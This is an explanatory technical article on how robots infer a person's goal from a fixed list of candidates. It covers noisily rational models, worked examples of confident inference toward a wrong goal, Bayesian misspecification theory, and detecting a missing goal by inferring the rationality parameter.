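# Inferring a person's goal when the robot's list of goals is wrong, and adding new goals to it

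## What a robot assumes about a person's goal

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Robots need it when they work near or with people, such as when a drone crosses an occupied room, a person steers an assistive arm with a joystick, or a kitchen robot fetches ingredients for a cook. Most methods start with a list of possible goals, which a designer usually writes in advance, and pick the one that best explains the person's behaviour so far. If the person's actual goal is not on the list, the robot cannot infer it, however long it watches.

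In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) deliberately left one of a person's goals off a robot's list. They recorded 16 people walking and then simulated a small drone flying among the recordings. In one layout, each person walked to two places on the drone's list and then back to the starting point, which was not on the list. The drone's model fitted the first two legs well. On the third, the person was still walking to a definite place, but no goal on the list accounted for it, so the movements looked irrational to the model. The drone flew at no more than a quarter of a metre per second in any direction and the person walked at about one metre per second, so the drone could not count on dodging at the last moment. It had to predict where the person would be, and that prediction depended on the goal.

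### From a goal to a score

In planning, a state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is what someone does next. For the drone, the state is the person's position on the floor and the action is her step in some direction. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for household tasks, where the state is a camera image plus the arm's pose, and the action is a hand velocity plus a gripper command. A goal can be a point on the floor, as for the drone, or a short English phrase such as "open the oven", as for the arm.

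A computer cannot compare behaviour with "reach the door" until somebody turns the phrase into an objective, a function that scores behaviour. For walking, distance does the job. If the person stands at x, takes a step u and wants to reach g, Fisac and colleagues give the step this value:

Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

The value of a step is minus its length, minus the straight-line distance from where it ends to the goal. Suppose a woman stands in the middle of a room, with the door four metres to the east and her desk four metres to the north, and moves one metre at a time in one of the four compass directions. If her goal is the door, a step east is worth −1 − 3 = −4, a step north or south about −5.12, and a step west −6. The robot's list of goals holds the door and the desk, but she wants to open the window, which is four metres to the west and not on the list.

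The same goal can be written in other ways, and the choice affects how the robot interprets a pause. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give every action a small penalty until the person arrives: 1 for a straight move, √2 for a diagonal one, and 1 for standing still. The formula above has no penalty for standing still, so a pause in the middle of the room scores −4 for the door, the same as a step toward it. Under the 2009 version, the pause looks inefficient and needs explaining, which matters because people do pause.

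Many things people want are not places at all. They concern how a task gets done, and here the usual device is a set of features with weights. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe an arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. Its objective has three features, each of which adds up over the whole movement:

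- efficiency, as the sum of squared speeds;
- the distance between the cup and the table;
- closeness to a laptop, which counts only inside a fixed radius around it.

The cost of a movement is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The weights (0, 1, 0) describe someone who cares only that the cup stays near the table. Other weights describe someone who cares about the laptop, or about both in some proportion. No setting of the three weights describes someone who wants the cup kept away from her own body.

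A person doesn't have to write a goal's cost function by hand. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) represents reaching a location as a sum of distances and pouring from a cup as a neural network that scores movements, and includes both in the same list of goals.

### Running the planning backwards

Planning goes from an objective to behaviour. Inference goes the other way. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the name for methods that, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it, infer a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Goal inference sounds like a different problem, but the calculation is the same. Both take a model of how someone with a given objective would behave and apply Bayes' rule:

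P(objective | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | objective) × P(objective)

After observing a person, the robot gives each objective a probability proportional to its likelihood times its prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if that objective were the right one, and the prior is the probability the robot gave the objective before it saw anything. In goal inference, the objectives are a few places or tasks. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they are typically all the possible settings of the reward function's weights. Any objective outside the set gets zero probability.

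The likelihood needs a model of how people act. If the model assumed that people act perfectly, one slightly crooked step would rule out every goal on the list. The assumption can also leave too many possibilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that many different reward weights make the same behaviour optimal, including the useless case where all the weights are zero.

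### The noisily rational model

The standard answer is to assume that people usually do what serves their objective, and that they make bad choices less often the worse those choices are. The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, gives each action the probability

P(u | x; g, β) = exp(β · Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′; g))

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ open to the person. The number β sets how closely behaviour follows the objective. At β = 0 the objective drops out and every action is equally likely. As β grows very large, nearly all the probability goes to the best action, and the model describes a perfect optimiser. In the room with the door to the east, a woman who wants the door steps as follows:

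| Her next step | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, toward the door | 25% | 56% | 99.3% |
| North | 25% | 18% | 0.4% |
| South | 25% | 18% | 0.4% |
| West, away from the door | 25% | 8% | 0.005% |

According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits direct paths very well and wandering ones very badly, while a low β fits almost any path moderately well but none closely. Most earlier work on helping a person steer a robot sets β to 1, according to Zurek and colleagues. Later methods estimate β from the person's behaviour and treat a low value as a sign that the candidate goal explains the behaviour badly.

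When the objective is a weighted sum, doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a β of 3 can't be interpreted unless the overall size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix the size by allowing only weight vectors of length one.

One of the model's two sources is cognitive science, where the idea is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people understand each other by inverting a model of roughly rational action. For the 2009 paper, they tested this on 16 people, who watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The ratings followed the model closely, and the version that fit best allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. This is good evidence about how observers attribute goals, but weaker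 evidence that people actually behave like the formula, because the experiment didn't study anyone's own behaviour. The experiment also used a closed list of goals, since the models assumed that every possible final goal was marked on the screen.

The model's second source is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ziebart and colleagues used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from around Pittsburgh to learn taxi drivers' route preferences. They scored each route by weighting features such as road type, speed, lanes and turns. Among the probability distributions over routes that matched the drivers' average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. It has the same exponential form as the noisy model, but uses the score of a whole route instead of the value of one step. On trips kept out of the training data, the model's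 most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. A step-by-step version of the noisy model got 77.3%, so most of the gain came from learning preferences rather than from scoring whole routes.

Scoring whole routes can give different probabilities from scoring single steps. If three routes from A to B are equally good and two of them share their first turn, scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Scoring turn by turn gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the other two. Fisac and colleagues score single steps, while Zurek and Bobu and their colleagues score whole movements.

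The taxi model also shows how closely preferences and goals are related, because it can infer both. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's weights stay the same whatever the destination, learned them once, and then used Bayes' rule to infer where an unfinished trip was heading. A car that has gone a long way west has taken a very poor route to anywhere in the east, so the eastern destinations become less probable. Gleave and Toyer judged that a later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular form of IRL by 2022.

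### Predicting, helping and learning

How a robot uses an inferred goal depends on whether the goal is meant to guide the person's behaviour or the robot's own. The drone is flying to its own destination and uses the woman's goal only to predict where she will walk. Fisac and colleagues assume that she does not react to the drone. If the prediction is wrong, the drone may come too close to her or take a long detour around a place where she was never going.

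In shared autonomy the person and the robot move the same machine. The person sends commands, the robot infers the goal, and the machine carries out a mixture of the two. Fu and colleagues write the mixture as

a = α · a_R + (1 − α) · a_H

with a_R for the robot's action, a_H for the human's, and α between 0 and 1 for the robot's share. (Zurek and colleagues use α for the human's share, which is worth knowing before comparing their results.) The usual set-up, as *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes it, is a belief over a discrete set of candidate goals together with a model of how a user with each goal would act. A mistake here is something the user feels at once. The arm pulls toward the wrong object and she has to fight it.

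A robot may also be learning what it should do itself. The person demonstrates a task by guiding the arm through it, or corrects the arm by pushing it while it works. Bobu and colleagues contrast this with pedestrian prediction, where the human and robot have separate objectives. In their own work, the human's input is evidence about what the robot's objective should be. I expect mistakes to last longest here, because the wrong objective keeps guiding the robot after the person lets go. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which their 2020 work extends, gives the example of a woman who pushes an arm because she wants it farther from her. The robot cannot represent that wish, so it changes its objective in a way she did not intend.

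### How the assumed objective can be wrong

The simplest failure is when the person's goal is missing from the robot's list, like the window. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that most approaches still assume a discrete set of candidate goals, although the ingredients in one kitchen could make countless dishes. In September 2026, Fu and colleagues reported the same assumption in shared autonomy. Longer lists help, but someone still has to think of each goal.

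A missing feature is harder to notice. The robot may have the right task and destination but still lack a term for something the person cares about, such as the distance between the cup and her body. In another of Fisac and colleagues' layouts, the person walks to a goal on the drone's list but steps around a coffee spill that the drone has no record of. She is going where the drone assumed, but its model of which routes she prefers is wrong because it leaves out the spill.

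A person's goal can also change during a task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason who is laying bricks with a robot's help. A rainstorm then drives the crew indoors, where they hang drywall instead. The water and buckets the robot has fetched are still useful, but any more mortar would be wasted. Even if both goals are on its list, the robot could keep fetching mortar if it treats the mason's old actions as evidence about the present goal. Most work assumes that a person's goal stays constant, and *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) still leaves goal changes to future work.

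Finally, a robot can be right about the objective but wrong about how people act on it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes a literal person, who just does the task, from a pedagogic one, who does it in a way meant to teach the robot. If the robot mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one, it reads too much into their choices, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it infers too little.

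An observer may not be able to tell these failures apart. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand the observer didn't know about. Applying Bayes' rule to a fixed list of candidate goals does not settle which explanation is right, because it compares the candidates only with each other. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct but never whether any of them is.

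The builder of a robot whose list of goals may be wrong faces these tasks in roughly this order. The robot has to weigh the goals on its list, detect when none of them explains the person's behaviour, and act sensibly in the meantime. It then has to work out why none fits, because a person changing her mind and a goal missing from the list need different fixes. If a goal is missing, the robot can learn it from the person or generate candidates itself, and it must then weigh the enlarged list again. Throughout, the person must be able to correct the robot or switch it off, whatever it has inferred about her. Someone also has to test whether the robot notices when a goal is missing.

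## Weighing a fixed list of goals, and what happens when the true one is missing

A robot with a fixed list of goals repeats the same calculation each time it observes the person. A designer must first supply the list, a starting probability for each goal, and a rule for the probability of each movement under each goal. The list may contain places, cost functions or both. Feature weights vary continuously, so the robot either tracks a probability density over all their settings or treats each point on a grid of settings as a separate goal.

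Designers mostly give every goal the same starting probability. The method in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), for an operator who steers a robot from a distance, starts this way. So do Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, whose simulated operator picks objects off a table. After each observation o the robot updates its belief b in each goal g:

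b_t(g) ∝ P(o_t | g) · b_{t−1}(g)

The robot multiplies its previous belief in each goal by the likelihood of what it has just seen under that goal, then divides by the total over the list so that the beliefs add up to one. It doesn't need to store earlier observations if the person's next action depends only on her goal and her present situation. The robot can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. The remote-manipulation method does this with the operator's motion commands and her gaze, and assumes that the two are independent once the goal is fixed.

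Designers have the most choice in how they define the likelihood. For short steps, they usually use the noisily rational model from the previous section, and some systems fit it to data. The model in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) scores an operator's input mainly by its angle from the best direction toward the goal, with β set to 10 after a search using 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. There may also be several sensible ways to reach a goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* handles this by giving each goal a bank of policies, which are rules for acting in every situation, and averaging the likelihood of an action over the bank.

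### Four steps south

Suppose a woman starts at the origin of a room and walks in one-metre steps east, north, west or south. The robot's list has two possible goals, A, which is ten metres east at (10, 0), and B, which is ten metres north at (0, 10). The robot gives each a probability of 50%, sets β to 1 and scores each step with the distance formula from the previous section.

She walks south. If her goal is A, the values of the four possible first steps are −10 for east, −11.05 for north and south, and −12 for west. Raising e to each of the four values and dividing by the sum gives a step south a probability of 19.1%. If her goal is B, a step south has the lowest value, −12, and a probability of 7.4%. The belief in A after one step is therefore 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.074), or 72%. She keeps going south for three more steps.

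| Step south | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Belief in A afterwards | Distance to A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1% | 7.4% | 72% | 10.05 m |
| 2 | 17.3% | 7.4% | 86% | 10.20 m |
| 3 | 15.8% | 7.4% | 93% | 10.44 m |
| 4 | 14.5% | 7.3% | 96% | 10.77 m |

The robot is now 96% sure that she is going to A, although she is farther from A than when she started. Each step was less probable under A than the one before. Each was also less probable under A than under random choice, which would take her south 25% of the time. The four steps together have a probability of 0.075% under A and 0.39% under random choice, about five times as high.

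The belief rises because of the division. A step south takes her sideways relative to A and costs her five centimetres of progress at first, while it takes her a full metre away from B. A is a bad explanation and B is a worse one. If both likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, the belief in A would be exactly the same, because the common factor cancels. The calculation is correct for someone who knows that the goal is A or B. The mistake lies in that assumption, and nothing in the update can correct it, since an unlisted goal starts at zero and multiplication keeps it there. (An explicit "none of these" option would change the sum, and the next section takes that up.)

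Tung and colleagues' system commits to a goal once its probability passes a threshold, which they set at 90% in their simulations. A robot using that threshold would commit to A after her third step.

A different starting belief only delays this. If the robot had begun 90% sure of B, it would still be 74% sure of A after the fourth step. Raising β makes the problem worse. At β = 5, a step south has a probability of only about half a percent under A and far less under B, so the belief in A jumps to 99% after a single step. A designer who sets β high because people in the training data moved efficiently also makes the robot quicker to settle on a wrong goal when the right one is missing.

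The robot's certainty also depends on where the missing goal lies relative to the known ones. If her second step had been west instead of south, it would have counted against A as strongly as the first step counted against B, and the belief would have returned to 50%. A missing goal to the south-west would therefore leave the robot undecided for as long as she zigzagged toward it, whereas one due south makes it sure of A.

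The same thing happens in shared autonomy, which *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, splits into predicting the user's intent and arbitrating between that prediction and the user's commands. Zurek and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that knew two goals by steering it along the best possible path to a third, unknown goal. One of the known goals fitted the movement less badly than the other, and the robot's belief in it quickly went to 1. If the robot's share of control had been tied to its belief, the person would have had no control left. They note that the belief stays spread out if the movement happens to be equally unlikely under every known goal.

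### Scoring a long arm movement

Summing over four compass directions is easy, but an arm with seven joints can move each joint by any small amount, many times a second. The value of one tiny motion toward a pouring position is hard to compute. Zurek and colleagues therefore give each whole movement a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The robot, however, has seen only the beginning of the movement. To find the likelihood of that beginning, it would have to sum exp(−β × cost) over every movement that starts that way, then divide by the sum over every movement possible from the same starting point. Both sums are integrals over a huge space of paths.

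They use Laplace's method, which relies on the fact that paths close to the cheapest one contribute most of such an integral. The method finds the cheapest path and approximates the cost around it by a quadratic, whose integral has a known formula. This gives

P(movement so far | g) ≈ exp(−β · [cost so far + best remaining cost − best whole cost]) × curvature factor

The best remaining cost is the lowest cost of finishing from the arm's current position, and the best whole cost is the lowest cost of the full movement from the start. The bracket is the extra cost of any detour the person has taken if g is her goal, and it is zero if she has stayed on a lowest-cost path. The curvature factor depends on how sharply the cost rises around the two lowest-cost paths, on β, and on the number of time steps. An ordinary trajectory optimiser can find both paths. The derivation requires a cost that adds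 up along the movement. Because it expands around a single lowest-cost path, it can give too little weight to a goal with two equally good routes around an obstacle.

The woman's walk is a check on the formula. After four steps she has walked 4 metres and is 10.77 metres from A. The shortest path from her start to A was 10 metres, so her detour is 4.77 metres. For B it is 4 + 14 − 10 = 8 metres. Leaving out the curvature factor, the odds for A are exp(8 − 4.77), or about 25 to 1, a belief of 96%. The step-by-step calculation gave nearly the same odds. Scoring whole movements makes the arm's calculation possible, but the robot still divides by a sum over the list, so it is nearly certain of A despite a detour of almost five metres on a ten-metre trip.

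Tung and colleagues' general formula uses the cost so far plus the distance remaining, without subtracting the cost of the best whole path. This makes no difference in the woman's case, because A and B are equally far from where she starts. But if one goal were two metres away and another five, the formula would favour the nearer one by exp(3), or about 20 to 1 at β = 1, before she had moved. If a designer wants that preference for nearby goals, it belongs in the starting probabilities, where people can see it. For their experiments, Tung and colleagues replaced the plain cost with a ratio that measures the path's efficiency.

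### Letting the goal change

Multiplying likelihoods gives an old observation as much weight as a new one, which is why the mason's robot in the previous section could keep fetching mortar after the move indoors. The usual remedy is a time update, a small adjustment to the robot's belief between observations. For example, Fisac and colleagues let their drone's belief about β slowly even out between measurements, which gives older observations less weight. They note that the parameters describing the goal can evolve in the same way.

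Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, write the time update for goals as a table of switching probabilities. The entry H_ij is the probability that someone with goal i will have goal j at the next moment. Before each observation, the robot computes

predicted belief in j = Σ_i H_ij · (belief in i)

and then applies Bayes' rule to the predicted beliefs. They give a high probability to keeping the present goal and divide the rest equally among the others.

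In 500 simulated runs, a target changed its destination at random intervals of 30 to 100 steps. They compared their full method with versions that lacked one or both of its adaptive parts, which are the switching table and a running estimate of how directly the target moves. They call this directness α, and it plays the role of β. The figures are averages over the runs, and the last column shows how often the target was in the map cell to which the method had assigned the highest probability.

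| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Correct predictions of position |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.17 | 33% |
| Running estimate of α only | 0.16 | 34% |
| Switching table only | 0.31 | 55% |
| Both | 0.34 | 61% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the switching table. In one run with two changes of goal, the methods without it missed the first change, and after the second they placed the goal at the bottom right of the map, although the target was moving the opposite way.

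A time update helps much less when the true goal is missing from the robot's list. If the robot allows a 10% chance that the woman switches between A and B before each step, its belief in A goes to 72, 83, 87 and 89% instead of 72, 86, 93 and 96%. It then declines slowly as she walks on. The robot is less certain, but A and B are the only goals on its list, so the update can only move probability from one wrong goal to the other.

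### What "unknown goals" means in the 2025 paper

The method of Yin and colleagues uses a fixed list of candidate positions on the map, although the paper's title suggests that it needs no list. "Unknown" means that the algorithm is not given the candidate the target is heading for or the times when that changes. "Unknown kinematics" means that it is not given a value for how directly the target moves, so it keeps a probability distribution over α for each candidate and updates it with every step.

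In the main simulations the set had 45 candidates, most along the edge of the map and some in the middle. The likelihood of a move depends on the detour it causes, which is the cost of the move plus the lowest cost of reaching the candidate from the new position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the old one. For the walking woman this gives the same probabilities as the action values used above, because the last term is the same for every step she could take. The algorithm computed the routes around the map's obstacles in advance.

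Every destination in the 500 runs came from the list of candidates, so the experiment shows that the method can follow changes among known goals but doesn't test what happens when the target goes somewhere else. Another test used recordings of real pedestrians, who had chosen their own destinations. When predicting 4.8 seconds ahead, the method was off by 0.34 to 0.46 metres on average across five scenes. Three learned predictors, scored by the average of 20 attempts, were off by 0.54 to 1.47 metres. On the more usual measure, which keeps only the best of the 20, the strongest of the three was off by 0.13 to 0.35 metres. Yin and colleagues argue that a robot has to act before it knows which attempt was best, which is a fair reason to prefer the average.

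A robot that only needs to avoid a pedestrian can sensibly use a spread of places as its list of candidate goals. If she is walking to a doorway that isn't on the list, a listed point a metre away still predicts her next few seconds of movement well. But a robot arm helping someone pick up a cup can't substitute the object next to the cup as the goal.

### Where the belief ends up

Statisticians have studied this situation since 1966, when Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* examined how Bayesian updating behaves with a lot of data but no true hypothesis. Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the belief ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) explains that this set consists of the hypotheses allowed by the prior that best approximate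 the truth.

"Best" here has an exact meaning. Let P(y) be the real probability of an observation y, and Q_g(y) the probability that candidate g gives it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q_g is

D(P‖Q_g) = Σ_y P(y) · log [P(y) / Q_g(y)]

The divergence D(P‖Q_h) is zero when candidate h's predictions Q_h match the true distribution P exactly, and it grows as the candidate gives lower probability to things that happen often. For a short list and independent observations, Berk's result follows from the law of large numbers. Each observation adds log [Q_g(y) / Q_h(y)] to the log odds of candidate g against candidate h, and the average of these additions approaches D(P‖Q_h) − D(P‖Q_g). If g has the smaller divergence, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the gap between the two divergences. Because the rate depends only on the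 gap, it is the same for a candidate with a divergence of 100 against one with 101 as for a candidate with a divergence of 0 against one with 1.

Suppose the robot watches only the woman's first step from the origin each morning, and she always steps south. Each candidate's divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to a step south, which is 1.66 for A and 2.61 for B. The gap of 0.95 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.6 every morning, and after ten mornings they are about 13,000 to 1. A model of someone stepping at random, which is not on the list, has a divergence of 1.39, so it is closer to her behaviour than either goal.

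Berk's proof assumes independent observations from a fixed source and, in Shalizi's words, "rather strong restrictions on likelihood functions and parameter spaces". *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) relaxes those restrictions and shows that the belief gathers near the minimum-divergence points in much more general models, though still for independent data. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two examples showing that it isn't enough for the prior to include the best candidate and that further assumptions are necessary. This concern applies more to rich, continuous sets of hypotheses than to a list of two places.

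Successive steps of a walk are not independent, since each starts where the last one ended. Shalizi extends the result to dependent data by replacing the divergence for one observation with its long-run average per observation. His theorem requires this average to converge for each hypothesis and sets conditions on how the prior relates to the process that produces the data. The probability of hypotheses whose average exceeds the minimum then falls toward zero.

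For the woman's walk, this theorem does not predict whether the robot will come to favour A or B. If she kept walking south forever, A and B would eventually lie in almost the same direction, due north behind her, and each further step would be equally improbable under both, so their long-run averages are equal. The belief in A would still level off above 99.99% because of the early steps. A robot can therefore become almost certain of a wrong goal even where the theorem does not predict it, and four observations were enough to produce most of that certainty.

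Candidates can also tie. If the list includes a third place, ten metres to the west, then after four steps south the robot gives 49% to each of A and the western place and 2% to B. Berk showed that the belief need not settle when the carrier, the set of best-fitting candidates, has more than one member. With two equally good candidates and noisy, independent observations, the odds between them drift like a random walk, so the robot can be nearly sure of one and then of the other even though the person's behaviour hasn't changed.

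When the candidates form a continuous range, as feature weights do, a learner can come to favour one over others that fit the data equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker whose career has failed. She can conclude that she has no ability, which explains the failure whatever her circumstances, or that she has some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel, which is true only at one precise setting. Jin proves that the worker's belief concentrates on the first explanation, because it needs fewer coincidences. If the same holds for feature weights, a robot may come to favour one account of a person's preferences because many nearby settings fit about as well, even if no observation separates it from a rival.

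A robot's help complicates all of these results because it changes the data. Once a robot arm starts pulling toward A, some of the movement toward A is the robot's own. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions affect what they observe. Berk's result applies if their behaviour settles down, but it doesn't establish whether that will happen. *TASC* (2025), a method for helping people operate a robot hand, avoids part of the problem. It infers the goal from how the user moves the hand through space and helps only with the hand's rotation, so the robot's help doesn't feed back into the evidence.

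### What a longer list buys and costs

Adding goals in advance helps a great deal if one of them is right. Suppose the woman was heading for C, ten metres south at (0, −10), and C had been on the list from the start with a probability of one third. Her first step has a probability of 54% under C, so the robot's belief in C would rise to 67% after that step and 99% after four. A goal close to the true one also helps. A place ten metres to the south-east would give her first step a probability of 40%, which is better than chance, so the robot would expect her to go roughly the right way. In the terms of Berk's theorem, adding goals can lower the smallest divergence on the list but never raise it.

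Computing time is the most obvious drawback of a long list, but it is small when the goals are places on a map. Yin and colleagues measured 4.3 milliseconds per step with 50 candidates and 4.9 with 150, using their finest grid and most demanding prediction settings. For a robot arm, computing time grows faster in practice because each candidate needs its own optimised paths. Zurek and colleagues note that the work increases in proportion to the length of the list, though separate processors can plan for different goals at the same time.

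The more serious problem with adding goals is that the robot can confuse them with one another. Length alone adds only a few steps. Against one rival like A, the belief in C reaches 90% after two steps, and against 149 rivals that are all as easy to tell from C as A is, it would pass 90% after six. But when designers add goals, many of them end up close to goals already on the list, and the robot takes longer to tell those apart. Tung and colleagues simulated an operator reaching for one of several objects on a table, with noise in the joystick commands. With random layouts, the robot's final guess was right 92% of the time with two objects, 91 to 100% with three, 88% with five and 25% with eight. Choosing the layout to keep the objects distinguishable raised the eight-object figure to 54%. The scenes differed in more than the number of objects, so the drop is not purely an effect of the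 longer list. The true goal was among the candidates in every trial.

Some designers therefore shorten the list. *TASC* uses a graph of which objects can act on which others. While the user is reaching for something, it considers only objects that can be used on another object, and once she holds one, it considers only the objects connected to it in the graph. This reduces ambiguity in a cluttered scene, but a user whose goal the graph leaves out is in the same position as the woman walking south. Any fixed list involves this trade-off, because adding goals makes the true one less likely to be missing but makes the listed goals harder to tell apart.

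Making the list longer never makes it complete. Fu and colleagues have a language model propose the goals, and they still allow for the possibility that none of the proposals is what the person wants. A belief of 96% looks the same whether or not the true goal is on the list. The likelihoods do differ, but the division that turns them into beliefs removes the difference. Four steps straight toward C have a probability of 8.9% under C, while the four steps south have a probability of 0.075% under A.

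## Detecting that no candidate explains the behaviour

To notice that a goal is missing, a robot has to check how well its best candidate fits, not only which candidate fits best. Raw likelihoods are hard to use for this on their own because they shrink with every step. A perfect ten-step walk from the origin to C has a probability of only 0.3% under C, about four times the probability of the four steps south under A. A fixed cut-off on the likelihood would flag anyone who walked far enough.

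A robot needs a standard of comparison to judge whether the likelihood of a person's behaviour is low. It can compare the behaviour with random movement, the best path to a candidate goal, what people heading for that goal would typically do, or recordings of past behaviour. Detection methods differ mainly in which of these they use.

### Confidence scores that cannot raise the alarm

Many systems report a "confidence" that only compares the listed goals with each other. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a vision-language model rates every instruction on a fixed list. The system calibrates these ratings on separate data and combines them over time with Bayes' rule. Its confidence is the resulting probability of the instruction it is currently helping with. A low value means the operator may want another instruction on the list. The value can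 be high even if she wants something that isn't on the list.

Measuring how spread out the scores are doesn't help either. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation* (2026) divides the scores of the top few guesses by their sum and computes the entropy, which is high when the guesses are about equally likely. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same entropy as scores of 0.009 and 0.001, so the entropy doesn't show whether all the scores are low.

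A score can avoid this division and still be a poor detector. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) gives each object the confidence

c = 0.3 · (agreement between the user's command and the direction to the object) + 0.7 · exp(−distance)

Every object can score low at once, so a low maximum score could serve as a warning that none of them is the goal. But the formula uses only current data and gives most of the weight to distance. If distances are in metres, an object one metre away scores 0.56 when the user steers straight toward it at full speed. An object ten centimetres away scores 0.63 when the user is moving at right angles to its direction, passing it on the way to something else.

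*GRAIL* (2026), a method for recognising goals, lists its closed set of candidates as a limitation and notes that goals outside the set require additional tools, such as novelty detection.

### Treating β as something to infer

Fisac and colleagues proposed inferring β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it, and reading it as the robot's confidence in its model. A low β then means that the model predicts her badly, whether or not she is acting sensibly. The robot keeps a joint belief over goals and values of β and updates it after each action u:

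b′(g, β) ∝ P(u | x; g, β) · b(g, β)

They used about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which made the update fast enough to run while a drone was flying. Bobu and colleagues used nine, from 0.01 to 100. With two goals and nine values of β, the robot updates 18 numbers at each step.

The table shows how this works for the woman in the running example. Each entry is the probability of her four steps under an explanation, divided by their probability under random choice, so an entry below 1 means the explanation predicts her steps worse than chance.

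| β | Four steps south, if the goal is A | Four steps south, if the goal is B | Four steps east, if the goal is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.0075 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 184 |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 256 |

When she walks straight to A, higher values of β explain her steps better. When she walks south, the lowest available value explains them best for either goal. If the robot starts with equal probability on all 18 combinations, it assigns 97% probability to β being 0.3 or less after four steps south, and 97% to β being 3 or more after four steps east.

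Inferring β also changes the robot's belief about the goal. After four steps south, the robot was 96% sure of A with β fixed at 1, but it gives A 58% and B 42% when it infers β. At a very low β, the robot expects almost random steps whichever goal she has, so her movements are weak evidence of which one she wants.

In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot finds the most likely value of β for each candidate and reports that no candidate explains the behaviour if all of these values fall below a threshold ε. In the running example, the robot would do this after the first step south, because even a single sideways step is slightly less likely than chance under A. Bobu and colleagues apply the rule to whole demonstrations and corrections, which contain more evidence than one step. For a person walking, a designer could make the robot wait until its total belief in low values of β passes some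 level, such as 95%. In the example, that total is 86% after the person's first step and 97% after her fourth.

Old observations can hide a recent change. Suppose the woman takes four steps east and then four south. The most likely β for A is then 1, although the last four steps alone would make it 0.01. Fisac and colleagues' time update, described in the previous section, deals with this by gradually giving older steps less weight, so a long walk to a known goal doesn't delay the warning when she sets off for an unknown one. If the robot discounts older steps faster, though, its confidence depends on fewer steps and one odd step has more influence.

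When a model has too many parameters for a joint belief, Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a single best estimate of the parameters and a belief over β for that estimate alone. The robot can then re-estimate the parameters when β falls.

### What β did when a feature was missing

Bobu and colleagues tested the joint belief on their cup-carrying arm, using demonstrations. The candidates were 19 weightings of the arm's three features (efficiency, table and laptop), each paired with nine values of β, which gave 171 combinations. In the likelihood, they summed over 1,500 sample movements instead of every possible movement. They produced each sample by choosing random weights and computing the best movement for those weights. They acknowledge that this sampling has no theoretical justification, but report that it worked well in practice.

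The first tests used perfect simulated demonstrations. When the demonstration kept the cup near the table, the robot gave the highest β to the correct weighting. When it kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all 19 weightings at the lowest values of β. Because the demonstration was perfect, the low β came entirely from the missing feature.

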